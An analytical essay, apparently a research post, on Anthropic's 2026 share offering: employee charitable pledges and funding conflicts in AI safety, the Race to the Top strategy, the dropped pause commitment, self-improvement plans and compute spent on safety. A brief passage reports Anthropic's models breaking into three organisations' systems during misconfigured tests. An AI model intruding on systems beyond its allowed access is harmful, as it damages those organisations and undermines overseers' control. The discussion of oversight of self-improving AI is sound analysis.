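Most of the promised money isn't available yet. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about 3.37 million shares for over $280 million the day after trading began, but that was only 1.4% of their holdings, and they might not donate the proceeds. In October, Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* noted that it was unclear how the fund would turn its shares into cash.

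Donors can also give away shares long before any charity gets money. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds. People give shares to these accounts, usually for an immediate tax deduction, and recommend grants from them later. A donor who opens one in 2027 could leave most of the money there for years.

Safety work must then compete with other causes. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might, for example, make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups directly, such as people harmed by changes in the labour market. UA.News describes a $200 million commitment to study AI's effect on workers as the fund's first, but Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's statement, describes it as money the company had already promised. In either case, the money is not for preventing loss of control or the misuse of models.

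Anthropic's founders' stated reason for giving is broader than AI safety. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes Amodei's fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That fear could lead him to fund poor households rather than safety researchers.

Anthropic's employees are more likely to support safety groups. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. They may also be a small minority of the staff. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through the EA group Giving What We Can, according to a Financial Times count cited by Dagens PS. Anthropic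 has about 5,300 employees, about half of whom take part in the matching programme. Its early employees probably include more effective altruists and hold far more stock, so a headcount may understate the movement's share of the money.

The employees' pledges and the match are worth about $66 billion at $83 a share. Even 1% of that would give safety organisations $660 million, about nine times what METR raised in half a year.

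The existing total is hard to establish. KSL's figure of more than $8 billion for Coefficient Giving since 2014 covers all of its causes. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described $37.8 billion as nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history, which implies about $4 billion. Neither figure separates AI safety from other causes, so neither shows how much of the field already depends on one funder.

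New donations may also replace existing ones. In July, Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work. If another donor moved $50 million out of AI safety because Anthropic's staff were about to give $100 million, the field would gain only $50 million. The prospect of new money can also lead donors to give earlier. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that donations made before the windfall were worth more because charities would soon have plenty of money.

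### Votes tied to charitable pledges

Pledging shares may also give employees a say in running Anthropic. One of the company's five share classes, Class E, is for employees other than the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Class E shares carry votes on limited matters and no right to profits. From a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz adds that each employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The other press accounts don't mention this, so the claim depends on his reading.

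If Mowshowitz is right, an employee who pledges 100,000 shares has roughly ten times the votes of one who pledges 10,000. He also says the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

The arrangement favours people who have given up some of their personal stake in the share price, which could make them more willing to accept a costly delay for safety's sake. But it also gives staff a non-charitable reason to pledge, and it could let the same person fund an evaluator and vote on the affairs of the company it evaluates.

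The fund's shares and the shares that Anthropic gives charities to match employees' pledges are Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. A safety organisation that received them could sell them but couldn't use them to press for a safer policy.

### Earlier stakes and the OpenAI Foundation

Safety donors invested in Anthropic long before it went public. Coefficient's founders, Moskovitz and Tuna, gave their stake to a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. But if the non-profit keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic's success.

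Sam Bankman-Fried was another early investor in Anthropic, through his cryptocurrency companies FTX and Alameda Research. He was also a leading funder of effective altruism until FTX collapsed in 2022. Charities lost grants that his foundation had promised, and some had to return money they had received. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would be able to claw back gifts of Anthropic stock, even if the AI market crashed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. A crash would still hurt charities that had spent promised money before it arrived.

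When FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares, three foundations bought just under 50,000 of them to support responsible AI development (Omidyar Network, 2024). According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, the foundations paid $7.5 million in a sale worth $884 million, and Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, one of the buyers, said they were "under no illusions" about how much influence this gave them. A donor with such a small stake gains or loses money as the company's value changes but has little power over what the company does.

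When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, held about 26% of the new business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation said it would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit the risks of AI, but didn't say how it would divide the money. A 20% fall in OpenAI's value from that level would reduce the value of the foundation's stake by about $26 billion, more than its initial commitment.

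Safety groups funded by the OpenAI Foundation would depend on an organisation that oversees OpenAI and also gains from its growth. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund creates a similar but more direct conflict of interest, because Anthropic owns the fund.

### Whether the money softens criticism

A donor who owns AI shares can lose money when a grantee succeeds. Suppose someone with $1 billion of Anthropic stock gives $10 million to a group that campaigns for limits on data centres. If the campaign lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses another $10 million. An analyst told The Straits Times that slower construction of data centres could hold back Anthropic's development and revenue, and therefore its valuation. The donor may still think the campaign is worthwhile, particularly after promising most of the stock to charity, but a lower share price leaves less to give to other causes.

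*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an online essay, describes how effective altruists went to work for AI companies, became wealthy and began funding organisations that evaluate their employers. The essay argues that the movement is good at asking whether a project is cost-effective, but may struggle to ask whether donors' financial interests have shaped its idea of cost-effectiveness. For example, a funder might come to see work that companies welcome as practical and work that would slow them down as unrealistic.

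The AI safety field could become less critical of AI companies even if nobody changes their mind. For example, five groups might work with AI companies and five might campaign against them, each with a budget of $2 million. If new donors then gave $60 million to the cooperative groups, the critics' share of the money would fall from 50% to 12.5%, even though their budgets stayed the same. Participants in *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion among effective altruists, worried about this kind of effect because Anthropic's staff would probably share favourable views of the company.

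There is weak evidence of influence. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", but Coefficient could also have refused because it thought the campaign wouldn't work. The evidence would be stronger if funders without AI shares regularly supported groups that Coefficient turned down. Transformer thinks PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic of the AI companies, are unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic's stock. The new donors have not yet had time to prove this prediction right or wrong.

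Anthropic's political giving shows how a safety message can overlap with commercial interests. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. When it explained the donation, Anthropic also supported tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both policies might reduce security risks, but they would also hinder Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. The policies may still be right, but this overlap makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic supports them for their safety benefits.

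There are counterexamples, in which people in the field have publicly criticised a funder or a powerful figure. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, its main funder, and discussed whether Anthropic's money would distort the field. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which concern Anthropic's revised safety policy, one critic said that employees had repeatedly told him to treat the earlier version as a firm commitment. He was arguing with Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, previously ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), one of the largest funders of AI risk reduction.

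These cases can't show how often criticism goes unpublished. A test like the bond-rating study would track safety groups' reports or funding decisions before and after they accepted money from AI employees, and compare them with those of groups that refused it. Most of Anthropic's money hasn't arrived, so researchers could still collect the "before" data.

Refusing the money doesn't make an organisation fully independent either, as METR's worries about future access showed in the Hugging Face investigation.

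Non-profits also help the companies find staff, though the evidence is of contact with potential recruits rather than of hiring. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Transformer reports that this was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. A safety group that trains young researchers may prepare people for jobs at Anthropic even if it never promotes the company. Donations could strengthen this connection by funding more training and conferences, but they could also fund salaries that let researchers stay outside the companies.

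### Safeguards for grantees

More donors can make a non-profit more independent, but only if they don't all depend on the same company. Suppose ten donors each give the same amount on average, and each one's gift typically varies by 50% from year to year. The variation in the total is

50% × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r),

where n is the number of donors and r is the correlation between their gifts. If the gifts are unrelated, r is 0 and the total varies by about 16%. If all ten donors own Anthropic stock and r is 0.8, the total varies by about 45%, almost as much as with one donor. Adding money from the OpenAI Foundation might not help much, since investors treat Anthropic as a proxy for the whole AI sector. Their opinions may be correlated too, so a report that offends one donor could offend most of them.

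A non-profit can reduce these risks by selling donated shares at once and asking for several years of funding in advance. Selling the shares protects its current budget if their price falls, and a donor can't withdraw money already paid. The protection weakens as the grant runs out, because the organisation will want another grant.

Intermediaries such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy help wealthy people give to AI safety, so a donor needn't select or even know every recipient. The drawback is that a few grantmakers then make most of the decisions. Their staff can recuse themselves from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. For example, a staff member who owns Anthropic shares shouldn't decide whether to fund a group that evaluates Anthropic.

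Recusal works best when conflicts of interest are easy to define, but many conflicts in this field are personal. Karnofsky, for example, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Rules about share ownership would not cover a grantmaker whose friends work at the company or who hopes to work there.

Evaluators need the strictest rules because governments and the public may rely on their judgements. The policy that Karnofsky helped to revise requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. He has also observed that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might serve as reviewers. A non-profit could comply with a narrow version of the rule by owning no shares, yet still rely on Anthropic's staff for half its income. METR avoids this dependence by refusing donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but smaller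 organisations may find it hard to turn down such money, especially if other donors expect Anthropic's staff to fund them.

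## Safety-minded companies that compete at the frontier

Anthropic's staff have so much money to give away because the company has kept pace with OpenAI and Google. Its leaders say competing at the frontier helps make the whole industry safer. Critics, including a former employee, think it has mostly sped up AI development. Both could be right, since a company can spread good practices while pushing its rivals to move faster.

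### The case for leading

Amodei's theory, the Race to the Top, is that a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Other developers can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Talented people prefer to work there, so rivals adopt its practices to compete for staff. Customers sometimes create similar pressure. Its public analyses of risk also help governments oversee everyone else. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

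Amodei denies that the theory means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But it does give Anthropic a reason to stay near the front, because rivals can ignore a small laboratory that takes few of their recruits or customers. In October 2026, replying to criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that this pressure on rivals is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A month later, Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

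How much a company needs to lead therefore matters. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place. Anthropic has been less consistent in public. Calvin's criticisms included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei grouped that comment with the things the company could have handled better.

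In the earlier example, researchers added 2 units of protection a month, so a company that brought the dangerous capability forward by three months would leave the world with 6 fewer units when it arrived. The company's safeguards, and its rivals' copies of them, would have to add more than 6 units to leave the world safer. Amodei has not published an estimate of either the loss or the gain, and relies instead on Anthropic's record.

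### What rivals have copied

The best-known part of that record is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In its own review, Anthropic credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop similar frameworks, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Lawmakers in California and New York later wrote the idea into SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But METR had prototyped the approach, and might have persuaded the other companies without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's example probably still mattered, since a company can dismiss a non-profit's proposal as impractical more easily than a policy its competitor already follows.

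Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of imitation, because Altman made his pledge in direct response to Amodei's. But OpenAI also needed to reassure the public after the Hugging Face attack, and its pilot programs fell well short of the pledge.

Rivals have been less willing to copy practices that lose sales.

| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
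| Policy linking safeguards to capability | OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own | METR's earlier work; later, state laws |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI made the same pledge, then began narrower pilots | The Hugging Face attack; the White House accord |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Some advertise looser filters | Biologists dislike having harmless questions refused |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | None had followed by October 2026, as far as Amodei knew | They would lose the business |
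| Supporting limits on chip exports | OpenAI stopped supporting them | Chip suppliers oppose the limits |

Amodei cites the biology filters and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies as sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. They are good evidence that the company will give up revenue, but they lend little support to the Race to the Top, because competition has so far rewarded companies that did the opposite.

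Amodei is the main source for the claim that recruits' comments get other companies interested in a practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of what attracts staff. A record of what recruits said and what the other companies then changed would help settle the matter.

Good practices can also begin at companies that Anthropic's staff distrust. In late 2026, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which frontier companies normally keep secret. These losses measure how well a model predicts text, and companies could use such a measure to agree on a limit to the pace of progress. Shaya Zarkesh, who had recently left Anthropic, called the disclosure an "olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would publish theirs. He acknowledged that OpenAI might prefer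 this measure because the company would benefit from it.

### Why staying ahead can seem a moral duty

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before publishing his criticisms in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He accepts that the company's founders and staff sincerely want to do good, and thinks this is part of the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to use powerful AI well, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. A safety measure that might let a rival overtake it then seems morally as well as commercially harmful.

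A made-up calculation shows how far this reasoning can go. Let a be the chance of disaster if Anthropic builds the first dangerous system, b the chance if a rival does, and q the chance that Anthropic gets there first. The total risk is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise q by an amount g. Someone trying to minimise the total risk would skip the test as long as it raised a by less than

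g(b − a) / (q + g).

If a is 5%, q is 50% and skipping the test would raise q to 60%, the answer depends entirely on the company's opinion of its rival:

| Estimated risk if the rival wins | Highest risk Anthropic would accept in its own system |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 7% | 5.3% |
| 15% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 8.3% |

A company with a low opinion of its rival can justify taking more risk itself. This reasoning ignores how the rival will respond. If the rival skips its tests for the same reason, neither company gets ahead and both systems become more dangerous.

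Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep its opinion of competitors low, because its staff would find it harder to defend their contribution to the race if they decided that OpenAI could be trusted. He says individuals face a similar pressure, since people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he didn't recognise his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

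Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a former employee told The Washington Post that many staff consider it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. The employee isn't named, so they may not be a separate witness.

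The argument explains how good people could make bad decisions, but it can't show that any particular decision was bad. Anthropic might really be safer than its rivals, in which case some of the compromises would be worth making. Zarkesh may be biased too, since he gave up a job and has to live with that choice. And staff at any company that considers itself more responsible than the others could reason the same way.

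His claims about harm are harder to assess because he gives no measurements. He believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who train their models on its outputs, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that can improve itself. Anthropic says it is cracking down on copying by other developers, though its success is uncertain.

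He is most persuasive about negotiations between companies. Every proposed limit on the pace of AI would favour some developers over others, and every available metric has flaws. Perplexity, for instance, is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. A company that wanted to avoid a costly agreement could therefore always find a reasonable objection, and might not realise that competition had influenced its thinking.

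### How Anthropic's position changed

Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's attitude toward capability research. The company was at first unsure whether to do it at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually, in his account, came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. He joined in late 2024, so he didn't witness the beginning of this history.

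The early part fits Christiano's recollection that Anthropic kept its own forerunner of ChatGPT for research. In an early statement of its views, Anthropic said its motto was "show, don't tell" and that it had focused on releasing safety research for the wider AI community.

People disagree about whether Anthropic promised not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Some people in the field understood that it would not, while at least one employee never had that impression before joining. Critics also point to an early investor pitch, which reportedly predicted that the leading companies would soon be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If Anthropic never explicitly made the promise, it didn't break it, but it may have gained money and staff from people who believed in it.

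Matuschak raised an early objection to *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's statement of its strategy. He wrote in his notes that it did not discuss the incentives of the company's founders, funders or employees, who he said would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The Responsible Scaling Policy later partly answered that question.

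The clearest change is to that policy, whose 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under version 3.0, the company instead publishes safety goals, grades itself against them, and reports on risk.

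Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer while the others continued. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, accepts Kaplan's logic but finds it worrying that Anthropic dropped the commitment once it became a disadvantage. The post notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it, but acknowledges that this doesn't show that money caused the change.

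Kaplan's reasoning also weakens the case for the Race to the Top. If rivals reliably copied responsible practices, they would have made similar commitments to pause, and Anthropic's commitment would have put it at much less of a competitive disadvantage. The change suggests that the company no longer expected competition to lead rivals to adopt its most burdensome commitment.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that people had relied on the commitment, and that withdrawing it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. This is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on setting an example, because a company that abandons its commitments under pressure gives rivals an excuse to do the same.

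Zarkesh also gives an example about data retention. Some business customers pay Anthropic to keep no record of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to investigate. Anthropic decided to end this arrangement but then reversed the decision, and Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. The reversal fits the pattern described earlier, in which businesses want security for their own data more than protection for other people.

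Some of Anthropic's recent changes have also favored safety. Zarkesh credits the company with embedding evaluators, delaying a training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei says its theory of change has stayed the same throughout. That may be true, but the same theory supports very different decisions depending on how much Anthropic fears falling behind.

### What Anthropic told investors

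Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is useful evidence because false statements in it carry legal risk. But lawyers have reason to list every conceivable danger, so its warnings are less revealing than its account of how the business makes money.

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Its costs are much less flexible, since about 80% of its computing commitments at the time of the draft prospectus either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

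By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had grown to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. It would still owe most of the committed money if customers left for a better model.

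Anthropic could afford to pause for several months despite these obligations. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the coming year's commitments, and it raised more by selling shares in November. A much longer pause would be difficult because many of the commitments run for years and investors bought the shares expecting growth.

Amodei's calls to slow down have not yet interrupted Anthropic's model releases or sales. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. These launches don't directly contradict Amodei's position, because he asked for slower improvement in capabilities across the industry and didn't promise to stop releasing models.

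Anthropic has also held back finished models. It had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but waited until June to make them generally available, while it improved its cybersecurity safeguards and let selected partners fix weaknesses in their systems. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used this example to defend the company. He estimates that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead.

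The most consequential part of the prospectus is about using AI to build AI. If each generation of AI systems does much of the work of creating the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could become very fast. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, by the company's own measure.

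In an amended filing, Anthropic warned that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", and that models could improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company hasn't always recognised past accelerations promptly. Anthropic has not found that any current model crosses the threshold. It doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design future models without meaningful human oversight.

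Amodei is in a difficult position because he wants laws that limit the speed of self-improvement, while Anthropic tells investors that it must pursue self-improvement to survive. A company can consistently ask for a limit on everyone and keep going until the limit exists, but if its rivals all do the same, they will all keep going. Anthropic has set itself one small limit, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as such.

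### The strategy that critics infer

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a more ambitious plan from the company's behaviour:

1. Race to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control.
2. Pause, and spend the lead over rivals on alignment research.
3. Complete the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely rapid self-improvement) and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step meant to end the danger from other AI projects.

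Anthropic has not published such a plan, and Amodei's denial that he is rushing to build safe AI first conflicts with it. The inference is still worth taking seriously because CA23 concedes several points to the company before criticising it. The post grants that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and that Anthropic has one of the few complete plans for achieving it. It also accepts that Anthropic's current models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. It adds that people today are not very moral, which might justify letting Anthropic gain power.

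CA23 also concedes that the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought AI risks were serious, so a strategy that works best when the risk is negligible fits poorly with their beliefs.

The main practical objection is that Anthropic may not have much of a lead to use. CA23 forecasts a lead of less than a month. Amodei has claimed a lead of several months for Mythos, but he has also said that the gap between American companies is usually a few months at most. If the lead were one month, Anthropic would have only that month to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. Automated researchers could do more in that time, but people would still have to check their work.

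Commercial success seems to have given Anthropic political influence. The company supported California's SB 53 and says it argued for a stronger version. It has also used its influence in ways that safety advocates opposed, including on a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. This influence improves safety only if Anthropic keeps using it for that purpose when doing so seriously hurts its own interests.

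Some critics think a company in this position should do more than engineer carefully. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds such a dangerous technology because others would build it anyway has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Amodei's proposals for legislation and international coordination are steps in that direction. Whether they are enough depends partly on how much Anthropic would give up to get them adopted.

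Others want safety-minded companies to stop, whatever their rivals do. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes this demand. As Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so it is important to have companies in the race that take alignment seriously. He argues that if those companies stop alone, the others will build the first very powerful systems. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that resigning with a public warning clearly works.

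The disagreement is about whether a careful company reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Alexander's argument is strong if Anthropic's methods can make a powerful system safe and its rivals would continue at the same pace without it. It is much weaker if alignment is likely to fail at every company, because then a careful company's win would do little good. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz notes that he hasn't explained how the company would find that out.

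### When only careful companies adopt safety research

Safety research could also make the race more dangerous without anyone at a careful company lowering their standards. Suppose researchers discover that models need an expensive new safeguard. If no law requires it, careful companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless companies ignore it and take the lead. More research would then mean a more reckless leader. The argument has four premises:

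1. Companies with more capable models improve faster, so a small lead grows.
2. Companies with higher safety standards develop capabilities more slowly.
3. A reckless leader is more likely than a careful one to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong regulation, careful companies adopt more of what safety research recommends.

Chance also affects which company leads the race. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are otherwise equal, and luck typically moves each one's next model a month earlier or later. If safety work delays the careful company by half a month, it has about a 36% chance of finishing first. If the delay is two months, its chance falls to about 8%. Moderate safety standards may therefore let careful companies lead some of the time, while demanding standards that reckless companies don't follow could leave careful ones permanently behind.

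There is little evidence so far that a company with a lead will extend it. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and then, in Mowshowitz's judgement, had the best model again with Opus 5.5. Companies catch up by copying published methods, hiring one another's staff and training on one another's outputs. That could change if AI systems take over most AI research, since the company with the best model would also have the best researchers. Anthropic's warning to investors that it must close the loop on AI research or lose suggests that its leaders take this possibility seriously.

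Safety standards sometimes slow companies down, as the delay to Mythos shows, but they can also help. RLHF made OpenAI's models much easier to sell, and Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, has become one of the most valuable AI companies in the world. Safeguards slow a company down when they use a lot of computing, turn away paying customers or postpone training, but not when customers want them.

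A reckless company in the lead seems more dangerous than a careful one almost by definition, but the total danger also depends on how fast everyone is moving and how closely the others follow. A careful company that reaches a dangerous capability early may show less careful rivals how to get there. Being careful also doesn't guarantee good results. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The company at first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration, but later withdrew that position.

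For safety measures that cost money, the best-supported premise is that companies adopt them unevenly. No rival has followed Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and some rivals use Anthropic's strict biology filters to promote their own products. But safety research with commercial benefits, such as RLHF, has spread to almost every developer. Research that helps developers find faults cheaply should spread in the same way, so the argument gives funders a reason to favour safety methods with a low alignment tax.

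Where a method must be expensive, the argument supports requiring every frontier company to use it. That is a reason to spend more on regulation, but a weak reason to spend less on research, because governments can't require a safeguard that nobody has developed or a test that doesn't work. California's SB 53 turned a voluntary framework into a legal duty, which was possible because companies had already written frameworks that lawmakers could use as a model. A law that covers one state or country can leave reckless developers elsewhere free to move ahead, which is why Amodei also wants an agreement with China.

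## How much compute and staff safety work takes from capability research

A safeguard slows a company down if it takes chips or researchers away from building more capable models. Companies say little about how they divide either between safety and capability work. The most detailed public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing power (compute) it used for AI research and development in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, safety work probably slows the company's capability research by about 3%.

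### What Anthropic has disclosed

The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post in which Anthropic proposed that AI developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the sample week as 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among Anthropic's examples of safety work.

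Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, in which AI agents do much of the work. That compute is already part of the research total, so the two percentages can't be added. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, it would account for half of the compute spent on safety, and safety's share of the remaining research compute would be 4%.

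The 12% figure is relevant to whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety, a question that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises. In that week, at least, safety had a larger share of the automated work than of the non-automated work, but about 88% of the compute for automated research went to other things.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The company did acknowledge that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that its financial return is unclear. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the later public version, concludes that Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

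Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in that period did not go to serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73%, safety's 6% share of research compute would have cost about $390 million in those six months. This rough estimate could be too high, because the 73% includes free users and internal use. It also leaves out safety researchers' salaries.

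Compute is a poor measure of those salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. A team that reads transcripts or designs tests may use few chips. Moves of staff from capabilities to safety, which Zarkesh described, could therefore matter a great deal without changing the 6% much. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would reveal such moves.

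### Why the percentages are hard to compare

A safety share depends on what the company counts as safety and what it divides by. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative company that uses its compute as follows: 64% for capability research, 4% for research with minimal effects on capability, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, 21% for serving customers and 7% idle. If all of the research in the 4% category is safety work, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

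| What it counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% |
| Research only | Research compute | 6% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

News reports have already confused Anthropic's figures in this way. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6–12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". But the figures are shares of research compute only, and they cover more safety work than monitoring. If research used 73% of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the company's total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven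 work. Mint, Business Today and The Indian Express all describe it as the share that went to safety work, which is more likely to be right.

OpenAI has reportedly shifted 5–10% of its compute to safety work. If that means 5–10% of all its compute, and research uses about half of the total, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, the shift would equal 10–20% of research compute. The shift also adds to whatever compute safety work already had, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a total. The two figures therefore can't be used to determine which company does more.

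Labelling is harder, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. Dean and Larsen would count compute as capability research if the work improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, RLHF would be capability research. A company that labelled projects by their stated aim would count it as safety work and report a higher safety share. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, but Gan notes that they rely on "best-effort labels".

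Measurements from a single week can also be misleading. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute and capability research uses 94. If the company stops half of its capability research for a week, safety's share rises from 6% to about 11% without any extra safety work. A large training run would lower the share. Regular reports would smooth out these swings, and Anthropic says it plans to publish them.

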